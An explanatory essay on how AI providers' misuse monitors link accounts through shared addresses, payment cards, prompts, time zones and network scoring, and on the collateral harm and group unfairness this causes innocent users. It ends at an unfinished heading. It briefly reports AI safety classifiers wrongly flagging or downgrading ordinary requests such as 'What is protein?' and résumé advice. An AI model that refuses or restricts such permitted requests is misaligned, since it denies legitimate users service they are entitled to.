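# Fairness and collateral harm when AI misuse monitors penalize users for resembling flagged accounts

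## What does it mean to be penalized for resembling a flagged account?

Companies that offer AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini forbid uses such as fraud, malicious hacking and planning violence. Each company enforces these rules with a misuse monitor, a system of software and people that detects forbidden uses and acts on the accounts responsible. A flagged account is one that the monitor has marked, rightly or wrongly, as misusing the service. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports banning 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026.

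Much of the evidence against an account comes from what its owner typed, but some can come from similarities to other people's accounts. Even an innocent user may share an internet address, payment card, device, daily pattern of activity or prompting style with accounts the company has already flagged. These shared features are linkage signals, and penalizing an account partly because of them is similarity-based enforcement.

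### One account's path through the monitor

A hypothetical freelance translator rents a desk in a shared office. She is translating a police file on a fraud ring and pastes scam emails into an AI chatbot. Thirty other tenants use the same internet connection and chatbot, and one of them uses the chatbot to run scams.

The company first collects signals. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the main tool for this, a classifier, which is a version of Claude prompted or trained to detect one kind of violation during a conversation. A fraud classifier might well flag the scam emails. The shared internet address is a second signal, if the company uses it.

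Monitors then use these signals to calculate a score. In its abuse monitoring for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft considers how often harmful content appears in a customer's prompts and the model's replies, and how severe it is. It also gives its business customers a list of their potentially abusive users, with an "abuse score" for each.

An account faces consequences once its score crosses a threshold set by the company. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people. For customers who connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic ties warnings to thresholds of violating behavior across the customer's entire account, so one employee's prompts can count toward a warning to the whole firm.

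A person may or may not review the case next. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, describes trained reviewers who read a flagged conversation in context because automated systems can miss intent. OpenAI's general policy page, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, is less definite, stating that staff "may review" flagged content. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the policy for developers who use Gemini, also uses "may".

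If the decision goes against the translator, she is penalized and can usually appeal. OpenAI includes an appeal link in notices of warnings, suspensions and closures. For warnings and closures, it asks the user for relevant information about the account's activity and for reasons the decision may be a mistake. The translator can explain the scam emails but not the other tenant, whom she may never have met and whose part in her case she may not have been told about.

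### Three grounds for a penalty

The translator's case combines reasons for a penalty that are better considered separately. A company can penalize an account for what the user asked, for the account's own history, or for its resemblance or links to other accounts.

A penalty based on a user's own request can be badly mistaken without involving any other account. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that in June 2026, asking "What is protein?" got a Claude Fable 5 user moved to a weaker model. Anthropic soon corrected that. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations by topic across many accounts, found that the company's classifiers had also wrongly flagged requests for résumé advice and for the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

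A penalty based on a user's history differs from one based on resemblance because the user's own conduct causes it. Suppose a security tester spends a week asking about software vulnerabilities and then asks for a packing list. Because its systems rated so many of the earlier requests as risky, OpenAI may by then be running an additional safety check on every request from that account to certain models, including requests unrelated to security. That check delays the packing list.

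YouTube, a comparable system, provides the clearest everyday example of a penalty for resemblance. In November 2025, it terminated the channel of Enderman, a technology creator with more than 350,000 subscribers. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), YouTube's systems had connected him to a Japanese channel with copyright strikes, but Enderman said he had no association with it. In an email about his second channel, YouTube explained that it was "linked to a channel that was terminated". YouTube later restored his channel and those of a couple of other users with the same complaint. SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* noted that outsiders cannot tell how YouTube decides that two channels are connected. Creator Handbook reported that YouTube reviewed hundreds of complaints on social media and concluded that most of its decisions had been correct and that there was no widespread bug.

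Resemblance to other accounts can also determine whether an AI company removes a user's account. Tamkin and colleagues describe a group of accounts that used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. This broke Anthropic's rules, but Anthropic does not generally remove an account for a single violation of that kind. After an investigation, it removed these accounts because they were acting in coordination, so a lone user with the same prompt would probably have kept the account.

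Outsiders often cannot tell which ground a company relied on, even when they can read its notice. In November 2026, Google disabled the account of a developer named Noah. *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's notice described the account as apparently created or used alongside multiple others to break its policies. This wording suggests a penalty for links to other accounts. But Noah later explained, and Google confirmed, that fraud detection had been triggered by a long period of inactivity followed by the start of a trial, both of which are facts about his own account. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and attributed it to its anti-hijacking systems. The case is therefore good evidence of a wrongful suspension, but not of similarity-based enforcement.

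### From a slower answer to a company-wide ban

Penalties range widely in weight. Leaving aside warnings, which by themselves take nothing away, they run roughly as follows, from the lightest to the heaviest:

- Extra checks delay the answer. OpenAI describes its account-level checks as temporary, though new risky activity prolongs them, and it tells users that a notice does not by itself mean they have violated a policy.
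- A weaker model replaces the one the user chose. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a developer's guide to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes how repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to a less capable model.
- An identity check makes the user prove who they are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for a physical government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, sometimes as part of "routine platform integrity checks". Digital IDs and temporary paper ones do not count.
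- A suspension cuts off access for a time. In OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers developers, the period is seven days unless support staff lift the restriction sooner.
- A ban closes the account. Google told users after the Noah affair that misuse of Gemini disables only that service, and only after a warning. Its written policy for developers is harsher, since for serious violations Google reserves the right to close access to its other services as well.
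- A ban on a whole organization cuts off everyone in it at once.

The order is not strict. A person with no acceptable document may find an identity check as final as a ban.

The last penalty on the list fell on a company called Belo in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut out more than 60 accounts with a message about an unspecified policy violation, and that access returned after 15 hours. The shutdown was apparently a false alarm. It shows that one decision can cut off a whole company, but not that Belo resembled a flagged account, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what triggered it. In its published rules, Anthropic explains how members whose own accounts are in good standing can request a review when it has paused their organization. OpenAI's rules allow it to cut off an entire organization over suspicious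 cybersecurity activity if the organization has not given each end user a separate identifier.

### How a good monitor can be mostly wrong

A hypothetical AI service has 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 of which belong to people who misuse it. Its monitor flags 90% of those 1,000 accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| | Misuse the service | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 |
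| Not flagged | 100 | 994,005 | 994,105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all accounts that misuse the service, here 0.1%. It can also be calculated for a single group of accounts. Each of the 4,995 innocent accounts that the monitor flags is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that are flagged, 4,995 out of 999,000, or 0.5%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that misused the service, 900 out of 5,895, or about 15%.

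A company could therefore truthfully say that its monitor leaves 99.5% of innocent users alone, even though about 85% of the accounts it flags are innocent. This happens because the base rate of misuse is low. Innocent accounts outnumber the others by 999 to 1, so a tiny error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the misusers. If 10,000 accounts misused the service instead of 1,000, the same monitor would make 9,000 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones, and precision would rise to about 65%. To reach 90% precision at the original base rate, the monitor could wrongly flag only 100 innocent accounts, or roughly one in 10,000.

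Human review can remove some of the false positives. If reviewers cleared four out of five wrongly flagged accounts and kept all 900 correct flags, 999 false positives would remain. Precision would then be about 47%, so slightly more than half of the remaining flags would still be wrong.

An overall false positive rate can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 20,000 of the innocent users write in the same language as a fraud ring, and that the monitor treats the language as a warning sign. It wrongly flags 1,000 of those 20,000 people, a false positive rate of 5%. The other 979,000 innocent users receive the remaining 3,995 wrong flags, a rate of about 0.4%. The overall rate is still 0.5%, but speakers of the language face about twelve times the risk that everyone else does. Language is a proxy here, meaning a feature that predicts a protected trait, such as national origin,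 without being one itself. Some laws restrict neutral rules that burden a protected group much more than others, an effect that American lawyers call disparate impact.

Collateral harm is any loss that enforcement causes to people who did nothing wrong. It can follow even from a correct flag, so counting false positives does not capture all of it. If one employee of a sixty-person firm commits fraud with a chatbot and the provider bans the whole firm, the flag was correct, but 59 innocent colleagues lose access.

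### Why companies look at other accounts at all

A company that tries to avoid these risks by judging each account only on its own conduct will fail to stop banned users who come back. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account whose owner later carried out the deadly attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president writing to a Canadian minister, disclosed that the attacker had used a second account. OpenAI already had a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary promised to strengthen that system. OpenAI now says that when it bans someone it may also ban "other accounts of the same user" and try to stop new ones.

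A company that penalizes an account for resembling a flagged one has to infer that both belong to the same person. If they do, the penalty follows from that person's own history; otherwise, the company has punished someone for a stranger's conduct. The penalized user sees only the penalty.

Banning one account does very little against organized groups, which can replace it. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The company said of the resale networks involved, "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time.

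Coordinated misuse can also look harmless when each account is viewed alone. Tamkin and colleagues describe many accounts that each asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff found the pattern only by comparing accounts, and after investigating, they removed the accounts for coordinated abuse. In a simpler case from *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which fakes clicks to defraud advertisers. A long look at that user's activity may show which, but it may not be enough when the work is spread over hundreds of accounts.

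In the paper that reports the keyword network, Tamkin and colleagues also warn that automatically banning everyone in a suspicious group of conversations could punish users who had broken no rules. As of December 2024, Anthropic took no automated action based on such groupings alone.

Resemblance to a flagged account is evidence of misuse, so it is hard to give up. In the translator's office, one account in 31 misuses the chatbot. If the office's accounts belonged to the invented million, an account picked at random from that address would be about 32 times as likely to be a misuser as one picked from the whole service. Ignoring the address would throw away useful information, but banning it would remove thirty people who had done nothing along with one scammer. It is hard to tell who bears errors like these, and whether they are the same kinds of people each time, because a wrongful ban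 that nobody rechecks looks exactly like a correct one in the company's records.

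## How do AI companies link one account to another?

AI companies publish very little about how they routinely link accounts. Outsiders learn mainly from announcements of large campaigns that a company has already stopped. These announcements are a good guide to which signals companies use, but they cover the cases in which a company is most confident in its links, so they reveal little about how often those signals link accounts wrongly.

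### How Anthropic traced the distillation accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude without permission. The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them for MiniMax.

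That is an average of only about 700 exchanges per account. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported that in a later campaign Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, or about 26 per account per day. An office worker might easily send that many. An average can hide some very busy accounts, and some campaigns use each account more heavily. Anthropic's later figures for Alibaba, reported by ThePrint (2026), come to hundreds of exchanges per account per day. But in the April to June campaign, the total was far more suspicious than the typical account's activity.

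Anthropic compared the accounts' IP addresses to connect them. In DeepSeek's case, it also found shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. A payment method shared by many accounts suggests a single buyer, and traffic that rises and falls together suggests that one program is distributing the requests. Anthropic also examined metadata, the technical information sent with each request. It says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and allowed it to trace accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms.

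OpenAI has similarly linked accounts to an employer. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI told a US House committee about accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, who had allegedly tried to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Even an accurate link of this kind can prove little about one person, since an engineer at a rival laboratory may also want help with ordinary tasks such as planning a holiday.

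Each of these signals can have an innocent explanation, and one explanation can account for several signals at once. For example, a translation agency might have twenty employees who share an internet address, start work at nine, and use a prompt the owner wrote, with the agency paying for all their accounts on one card. Their accounts would match on all four signals because they work together. A monitor that treated the matches as four independent pieces of evidence would badly overestimate the chance of misuse.

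The wording of a prompt can be weak or strong evidence depending on how often it appears. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with real data and transparent reasoning. Anyone might write such a prompt, but Anthropic says variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

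So many near-copies probably have a common source, but that source could be innocent. If a popular online course handed out the prompt, thousands of students might send it in the same week. Most of them would presumably use it a few times and then ask about something else. The signs Anthropic lists include huge volume in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and the kind of content most useful for training a model. The students would match on repetition but probably not on the rest.

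### What happened to the unrelated customers?

The laboratories reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access through networks of accounts. One network of more than 20,000 accounts also carried requests from unrelated customers, which Anthropic says made the distillation harder to detect. Anthropic did not report how many unrelated customers there were or what happened to them.

Research on similar resellers gives some idea of who the customers may have been. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that claim to sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and found 187 research papers that used them. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of those papers. High prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions drive people to such services, and most of the papers' authors worked in places such as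 China, where access to some models is restricted. Customers may not get the model they pay for. Of the 24 model connections that the researchers tested, 11 failed a check of whether the model was the one advertised.

These customers share some blame, because providers forbid the resale of access, but someone who buys from a reseller to finish a thesis has no part in distillation. Even a correct ban on the reseller's account causes collateral harm to that person, who loses a service they may have already paid for and receives no notice because the account was never theirs. Anthropic requires users to log in with the banned account to reach its appeal form, which a reseller's customer presumably cannot do.

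The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Some of the requests exposed sensitive data, including working credentials tied to a Russian defense agency. The collateral harm to these customers could include a loss of privacy, since text they had typed into a Chinese chatbot ended up in an American company's misuse investigation.

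Anthropic's response also affects honest students, researchers and founders who never used a reseller. The company tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts.

### A feature of every account in a cluster can still be weak evidence

Companies often describe a group of banned accounts by features that many innocent people share. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned for apparent covert propaganda. Users in both clusters wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China and Singapore, and used VPNs, which hide a user's location.

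The rest of OpenAI's evidence was much stronger. Users in the first cluster asked ChatGPT to write comments as if from ordinary Americans, complaining that data centers were raising electricity bills. Likely fake accounts then posted the comments on X. The users also had ChatGPT polish work reports about building credible-looking social media personas. In the second cluster, one user described the social media accounts under their control as a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI could not establish exactly which institution these users worked for, but the evidence still showed what they were doing.

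An invented example shows how much the two kinds of evidence differ. Suppose a cluster has 50 accounts whose operators all write in Simplified Chinese through a VPN, as do 500,000 innocent users. Only about one in 10,000 of the accounts with both features belongs to the cluster. If all 50 operators have also uploaded a plan for running fake personas, but only five innocent users ever have, then about 91% of the accounts with such a plan belong to the cluster.

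Language and VPN use can therefore help describe a cluster, and perhaps help an investigator decide where to look next, but they cannot justify a ban for propaganda. For that, a company needs features that few innocent users share. For example, users in the first cluster tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, including Li Ying, or "Teacher Li". A dissident who writes to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and uses a VPN for safety shares both features with the harassers.

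OpenAI checked whether ordinary users also showed one of the signals it used to link accounts. Accounts from two suspected propaganda networks on X had quoted the same post by an unrelated person within a few hours of each other. OpenAI looked at every account that had quoted the post and judged that all of them appeared to be fake. If ordinary users had quoted it too, the overlap would have been much weaker evidence of a link. In another case, an account had posted the same images as an earlier Chinese operation, and OpenAI said this was not enough to establish a connection conclusively. This is good practice, but it is the work of investigators preparing a public report. Outsiders cannot tell whether the automated part of a monitor, which handles far more accounts, applies similar checks.

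A link can also start with another company's suspicion. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that were "potentially associated" with North Korean hacking groups after a tip from an industry partner. It thought some of the accounts might be related to an actor whom a "credible source" had connected to one of those groups, so the link to the group had two uncertain steps. The users had also been researching malware and phishing, which strengthened the case. If they had asked about something more ordinary, the case would have rested mostly on the tip. Anthropic also shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities.

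### What a missed link can cost

The strongest argument for linking accounts is the Tumbler Ridge case, in which OpenAI banned a user but missed their second account. That user killed eight people in February 2026 (AP, 2026).

O'Leary also explained what had happened to the first account in the letter that disclosed this. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether to tell the police. They found no credible and imminent planning, so OpenAI banned the account without referring it. The company has since made its referral criteria more flexible and would refer the same account today.

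Finding the second account may not have prevented the attack. O'Leary did not describe what the shooter had used it for. The referral criteria may have mattered more, since under the new ones the police would have heard about the first account months before the killings. Still, a reviewer who sees a new account without the user's old conversations may dismiss a remark that would look alarming next to them, and people could die as a result if the earlier ban was for violence.

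When O'Leary promised to improve detection, she committed to "prioritize identifying the highest risk offenders", which is much narrower than searching for accounts that look alike. A matching device or payment card could help the company tell whether a particular banned person has come back, but a shared language or country would hardly help. Tumbler Ridge is a good reason to search hard for a dangerous person's other accounts, but not to suspect strangers who write similarly.

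### Blocking one user instead of a whole organization

Many people use AI models through another company's app, so the AI provider sees requests from the app maker's account and may not know which person typed them. For example, if one of the 10,000 students on a study app keeps asking how to make a toxin, the provider may not know which student it is.

According to OpenAI's developer guide, the company sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk. If an organization's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off the whole organization's access to the model. In the study app, 9,999 students could lose the service because of one classmate's requests.

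A safety identifier can prevent this. The app attaches the same code to every request from a given student, and OpenAI advises developers to create the code by scrambling the student's email address or username so that it reveals neither. OpenAI can then delay that student's answers while it runs extra checks, or block that student without affecting anyone else. Under its current guide, risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry may lead to these restrictions. OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but does not require them, so the students' protection depends on a technical choice by the app maker that they will probably never hear about.

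Identifiers limit who is penalized, but they don't necessarily make the penalty milder. OpenAI reserves a complete block for violations in which it has high confidence, but says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block could last indefinitely. An identifier also covers everyone who shares a login. If three siblings share one account on the study app, blocking one of them blocks all three.

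OpenAI also tells developers to keep blocked users from opening new accounts, and warns that a developer's whole organization can lose access after repeated violations. So a small company with much less data than OpenAI has to decide whether a new customer is a blocked user returning, and it has a strong incentive to turn away anyone it is unsure about.

### When location or nationality is the reason

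A signal used to link accounts is normally a clue about what someone has done, but under a regional ban, being in an unsupported location is itself a violation. Anthropic lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, alongside repeated violations of its usage policy.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the company's regional rules to ownership. It bars any organization, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China. Anthropic argues that governments can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever the people who work there would prefer. The rule would cover a Chinese-owned design studio in Lisbon even if nobody there had ever misused Claude. Good behavior by the staff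 would not resolve Anthropic's concern, which is about what a government might force their employer to do.

To enforce a regional ban, a company has to infer where people are. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding tool had used the computer's time zone, among other signals, to look for users in China without telling them. An Anthropic employee called this an experiment against unauthorized resellers and distillation, and said the company was removing it. A computer set to Shanghai time may well be in China, but its owner may also have just flown home from there. The Decoder reported no bans based on the check. Anyone wrongly banned because of such a check would struggle to correct the error, because they would not know the check existed.

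On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. The government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

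The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. No user's conduct led to it. Freifeld reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China and other countries of concern could deploy the models. Very few foreign nationals fit that description, so nationality was an extremely broad proxy for the danger.

Americans also lost access because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. Better information about nationality would have made the shutdown smaller, but only foreigners would have lost access. Anthropic now collects identity documents from some users. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who says this applies to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company has flagged for potential violations. Anthropic says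 it uses the data only to confirm who people are and to meet its legal and safety obligations. An order like the one in June would create such an obligation, and a passport, unlike most driver's licenses, states its holder's nationality.

In August, five members of the US Senate (2026) asked the administration how it would avoid cutting off foreign employees it had found to pose no security risk. They also asked how affected companies could challenge a restriction, but didn't ask the same for individual employees. A foreign engineer who loses access to a model at work would depend on the employer or the AI company to challenge the restriction.

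### The signals and who shares them

The table lists signals that AI companies have named publicly or that reporters have described. It also includes ownership and nationality, which are grounds for exclusion in themselves. The examples of innocent users come from reasoning about how people live and work, not from data on whom the companies have flagged.

| Signal | What it may reveal about misuse | Innocent users who share it |
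|---|---|---|
| Internet address | One operator or reseller behind many accounts | Tenants of a shared office, students in a dormitory, members of a household |
| Payment method | One buyer paying for many accounts | Families, small firms that pay for their staff |
| Synchronized timing | Software distributing work among accounts | Colleagues on the same shift, a class with a deadline |
| Repeated prompts | Bulk collection of answers to train a rival model | People who copied the same template from a course or an employer |
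| Metadata that points to an employer | Work on behalf of a rival laboratory | Employees using Claude or ChatGPT for private purposes |
| Tip from another company | The same operator active on several services | Anyone the other company suspected by mistake |
| VPN | An attempt to hide a location or identity | Dissidents, journalists, remote workers whose employers require one |
| Language of the prompts | Very little alone, though it may help describe a cluster | Everyone else who writes in that language |
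| Computer's time zone | Use from a region where the company does not offer its service | Travelers, emigrants who never changed the setting |
| Company ownership | Exposure to a foreign government's demands | Staff of a foreign-owned subsidiary |
| Nationality | Almost nothing about a person's conduct | Immigrants, foreign students, the AI company's own foreign staff |

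## How does suspicion spread through a network of accounts?

Once a company has linked accounts, it can treat them as a network and become more suspicious of any account linked to a suspicious one. Researchers have used this approach to look for accounting fraud, calling-card fraud and malware. No AI company has published an algorithm for this, so outsiders do not know which companies use one. The mathematics in this section comes from general research on networks, and the experiments come from comparable systems, such as a crowdsourcing platform and a set of credit records.

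### Passing a score from neighbor to neighbor

To build a network of accounts, a company would link any two that share a signal, such as a payment card. It would give each flagged account a high starting suspicion score and every other account a neutral one. A program would then repeatedly update each account's score using the scores of the accounts linked to it, until the scores stopped changing. The company would investigate or penalize accounts whose scores crossed a threshold.

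Danai Koutra's doctoral thesis, *Exploring and Making Sense of Large Graphs*, compares several versions of this method, which researchers call guilt by association. In one of them, belief propagation, the program repeatedly works out what each account's situation implies about each of its neighbors. Koutra derives a simple formula that approximates the result:

new score = (starting score + c × sum of the neighbors' scores) ÷ (1 + a × number of neighbors)

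A score is the estimated probability of misuse minus one half, so zero means there is no evidence either way. The constants a and c depend on h, the probability that two neighbors are both misusers or both innocent. They are a = 4g² ÷ (1 − 4g²) and c = 2g ÷ (1 − 4g²), where g = h − ½.

Suppose h is 60% and the company is 90% sure that Ana misuses the service, which gives her a score of 0.4. Ana shares a payment card with Ben, and Ben shares a device with Carla. The formula gives Ben a score of 0.08, or a 58% probability of misuse, and Carla a score of 0.016, or 51.6%. Each link cuts the score to a fifth. If Ben also shared a signal with a second account as suspicious as Ana's, his score would double to 0.16. A real monitor would start ordinary accounts far below 50%, because misuse is rare, but suspicion would still fade with distance and add up across neighbors.

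Suspicion can build up when many accounts share one signal. In the translator's shared office, 31 accounts use the same internet address, so a program that links every pair creates 465 links from a single fact. Only 30 of these links lead to the scammer, while the other 435 connect innocent tenants to each other and pass suspicion among them. If h is 51% and the scammer's account starts at 0.4, each innocent tenant ends up with a score of about 0.019, more than twice the 0.008 they would get if their only link were to the scammer. A company could avoid this increase by making the address its own node, so that each account links to the address instead of to the other tenants.

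A random walk with restarts gives results similar to those of belief propagation. An imaginary walker starts at a flagged account and follows links at random, but sometimes jumps back to a flagged account. An account's score is the share of time the walker spends there. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, uses the same idea. Koutra's thesis proves that belief propagation and random walks involve solving very similar equations, so a company's choice between them probably matters less than which links and starting flags it uses.

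### Why the method needs neighbors to be alike

Guilt by association works only if misusers tend to be linked to other misusers. This is a case of homophily, the tendency of people to be linked to others like themselves, which h measures in Koutra's formula. If h is 50%, c is zero and no suspicion spreads. If h is lower, c is negative, and a flagged neighbor makes an account look more innocent. That would be correct for some traits. In the thesis's example, talkative people on a dating site may prefer silent ones. Researchers call this pattern heterophily, and random walks cannot represent it.

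Homophily in conduct makes the method useful, since scammers often share cards and devices with each other. But people also share homes, offices and employers with others who speak their language or come from the same country. This social homophily may be unrelated to misuse, yet it strongly affects whose accounts end up close to a flagged one.

Fraudsters can weaken homophily in conduct by linking mainly to innocent accounts. The reseller that mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers gained cover this way. If nine of a misuser's ten neighbors are innocent, banning all ten because of that link alone would be wrong in nine cases. The link is still useful evidence, like the shared address in the translator's office.

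### What a graph neural network adds

The simple formulas use only links and starting flags. A graph neural network also uses facts about each account, such as its age, how many requests it sends and what they are about. It first describes each account with a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then combines the lists of an account's neighbors, for example by averaging them, and merges the result with the account's own list. After two layers, the list reflects accounts up to two links away, and a last step turns it into a prediction.

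The network learns from past cases how much weight to give each number, so nobody has to choose h by hand. It might learn that a shared address matters when the accounts are a day old and send identical prompts, but hardly matters when they are three years old and send different ones. This could clear many of the tenants in the translator's office of suspicion.

A network trained on past cases can also learn a company's old mistakes. If staff have mostly investigated people who write in one language, the network may learn to treat that language as a sign of misuse. Deleting the language from each account's data may not help, because the characteristics of neighboring accounts can reveal it. *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) traces bias to the links between accounts, the facts about each account, and the step that combines information from neighbors.

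Combining information from neighboring accounts also makes it harder to catch fraudsters who surround themselves with innocent accounts. Luan, Hua and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* that mixing information across links between different kinds of node makes them harder to tell apart. If a scammer is linked to nine ordinary customers, combining their information makes the scammer look more like an ordinary customer and the customers look a little more like a scammer.

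### Two groups that behave the same way

A hypothetical service has 1,000,000 accounts, with 900,000 in group A and 100,000 in group B. The groups might write in different languages. Both misuse the service at the same rate, and misusers are no more likely than anyone else to have links to each other. But the company has monitored group B more closely in the past, so 500 of its 1,000 flagged accounts are in B. As a result, one in 200 B accounts is flagged, compared with one in 1,800 A accounts.

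Each account has ten links, and 80% of B's links stay within B, so a typical B account has eight neighbors in B and two in A. On average, about 0.041 of those ten neighbors are flagged (8 × 1/200 + 2 × 1/1,800).

Because group A is much larger, the 200,000 links between the groups give an average A account only about 0.22 neighbors in B, and its other 9.78 are in A. Its expected number of flagged neighbors is 0.22 × 1/200 + 9.78 × 1/1,800, or about 0.0065. An innocent person in group B therefore has, on average, about six times as many flagged neighbors as an innocent person in group A, although the groups behave identically.

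| Who links to whom | Flagged accounts in B and A | Flagged neighbors expected in B | Flagged neighbors expected in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of B's links stay in B | 500 and 500 | 0.041 | 0.0065 |
| Links ignore group | 500 and 500 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 80% of B's links stay in B | 100 and 900 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

If links ignore group, everyone has on average one neighbor in B and nine in A, so the extra flags in B affect everyone equally. If flags are proportional to group size, one account in 1,000 is flagged in both groups, so it doesn't matter which group an account's neighbors belong to. When the groups behave alike, the gap therefore requires both homophily and uneven starting flags. If group B did misuse the service more, a gap could appear even if enforcement were impartial, and B's innocent members would come under suspicion because of their neighbors' conduct.

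All 500 flags in group B could be correct. Suppose that 1% of each group misuses the service, which makes 1,000 misusers in group B and 9,000 in group A. The company has caught half of the misusers in group B but only one in 18 in group A. If every flag is correct, appeals cannot close this gap, because it comes from the 8,500 misusers in group A whom the company has not found.

A single figure for the whole network would make the homophily look mild. In the example, 96% of all links join two members of the same group, compared with 82% if links ignored group. For group B alone, the share is 80%, compared with 10% if links ignored group. Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025) warn in *Homophily in Complex Networks* that the overall share is unreliable for comparing networks because it depends heavily on group sizes. Some of the measures they describe calculate homophily separately for each group.

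### When new flags become starting points

The gap can keep growing if the company starts each new search from the accounts it has just flagged. How much it grows depends on the rule for choosing which accounts to flag next.

If the company flags another 1,000 accounts, choosing them in proportion to how many flagged neighbors they have, about 411 will be in group B. That is four times as many as the group's share of accounts would predict, but fewer than the original 500, because some of the suspicion passes from B to A with each round. The old imbalance therefore weakens slowly and lasts a long time.

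Now suppose the company tries to be more careful and flags only accounts with at least two flagged neighbors. If links otherwise fall at random, this flags about 74 accounts in group B and 17 in group A, so 81% of the new flags are in B. An account in B is now about 39 times as likely to be flagged as one in A, because requiring two flagged neighbors roughly squares the original sixfold gap. In the next round, more than 90% of the new flags are in B. Each round does flag fewer accounts, since few have two flagged neighbors.

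Requiring two flagged neighbors instead of one harms far fewer people, since almost 10,000 accounts have at least one flagged neighbor and only about 90 have two. But the stricter rule concentrates the harm much more on one group. Both flags come from the same uneven enforcement, so the second doesn't protect innocent users the way more evidence normally would.

Human review might not expose the problem. Misuse exists in both groups, so reviewers who look mostly at group B will find most of their confirmed cases there, and those cases will seem to justify the extra attention. To learn that the groups behave alike, reviewers would have to check accounts chosen without regard to the scores.

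Penalties could also create new links between accounts. For example, someone who loses an account may borrow a colleague's, which ties the colleague to a flagged user. A related feedback loop affects social networks that recommend new contacts. Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) note in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* that such recommendations can reinforce connections within groups and put minorities at a disadvantage.

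### Do graph neural networks widen gaps between groups?

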